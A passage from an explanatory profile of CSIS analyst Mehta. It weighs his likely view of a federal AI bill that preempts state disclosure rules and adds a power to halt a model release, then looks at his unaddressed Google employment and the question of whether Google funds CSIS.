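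By the standards of Mehta's earlier writing, the bill gets the sequence right, because it would introduce federal rules at the same time as it preempted state laws. It would also create a power to stop a release, which he and Caroli had found missing in the case of Mythos. But it would preempt the kind of state disclosure rules they wanted Congress to build on, so much would depend on whether the federal versions were as strong. This is an inference from his published work, and he may have judged the bill differently on the podcast.

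### His Google years and CSIS's funding

No public remarks by Mehta about his work at Google have turned up. A natural occasion to discuss it was CSIS's *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*, an eight-minute episode from April 2026 in which the founding host, Gregory Allen, introduced Mehta as his successor. The episode's description mentions his CSIS post but not Google. In his first episode as host, on 28 May, Mehta turned to Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI after an introduction of less than two minutes, according to the episode notes in CSIS's *The AI Policy Podcast*.

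It is also unclear whether Google helps fund CSIS. According to a notice in Mehta and Caroli's report, the report was funded by "general support to CSIS" and had no direct sponsor. This rules out a Google grant specifically for that report, but general support can come from many donors, and the notice doesn't name them. CSIS's donor list is the obvious place to check.
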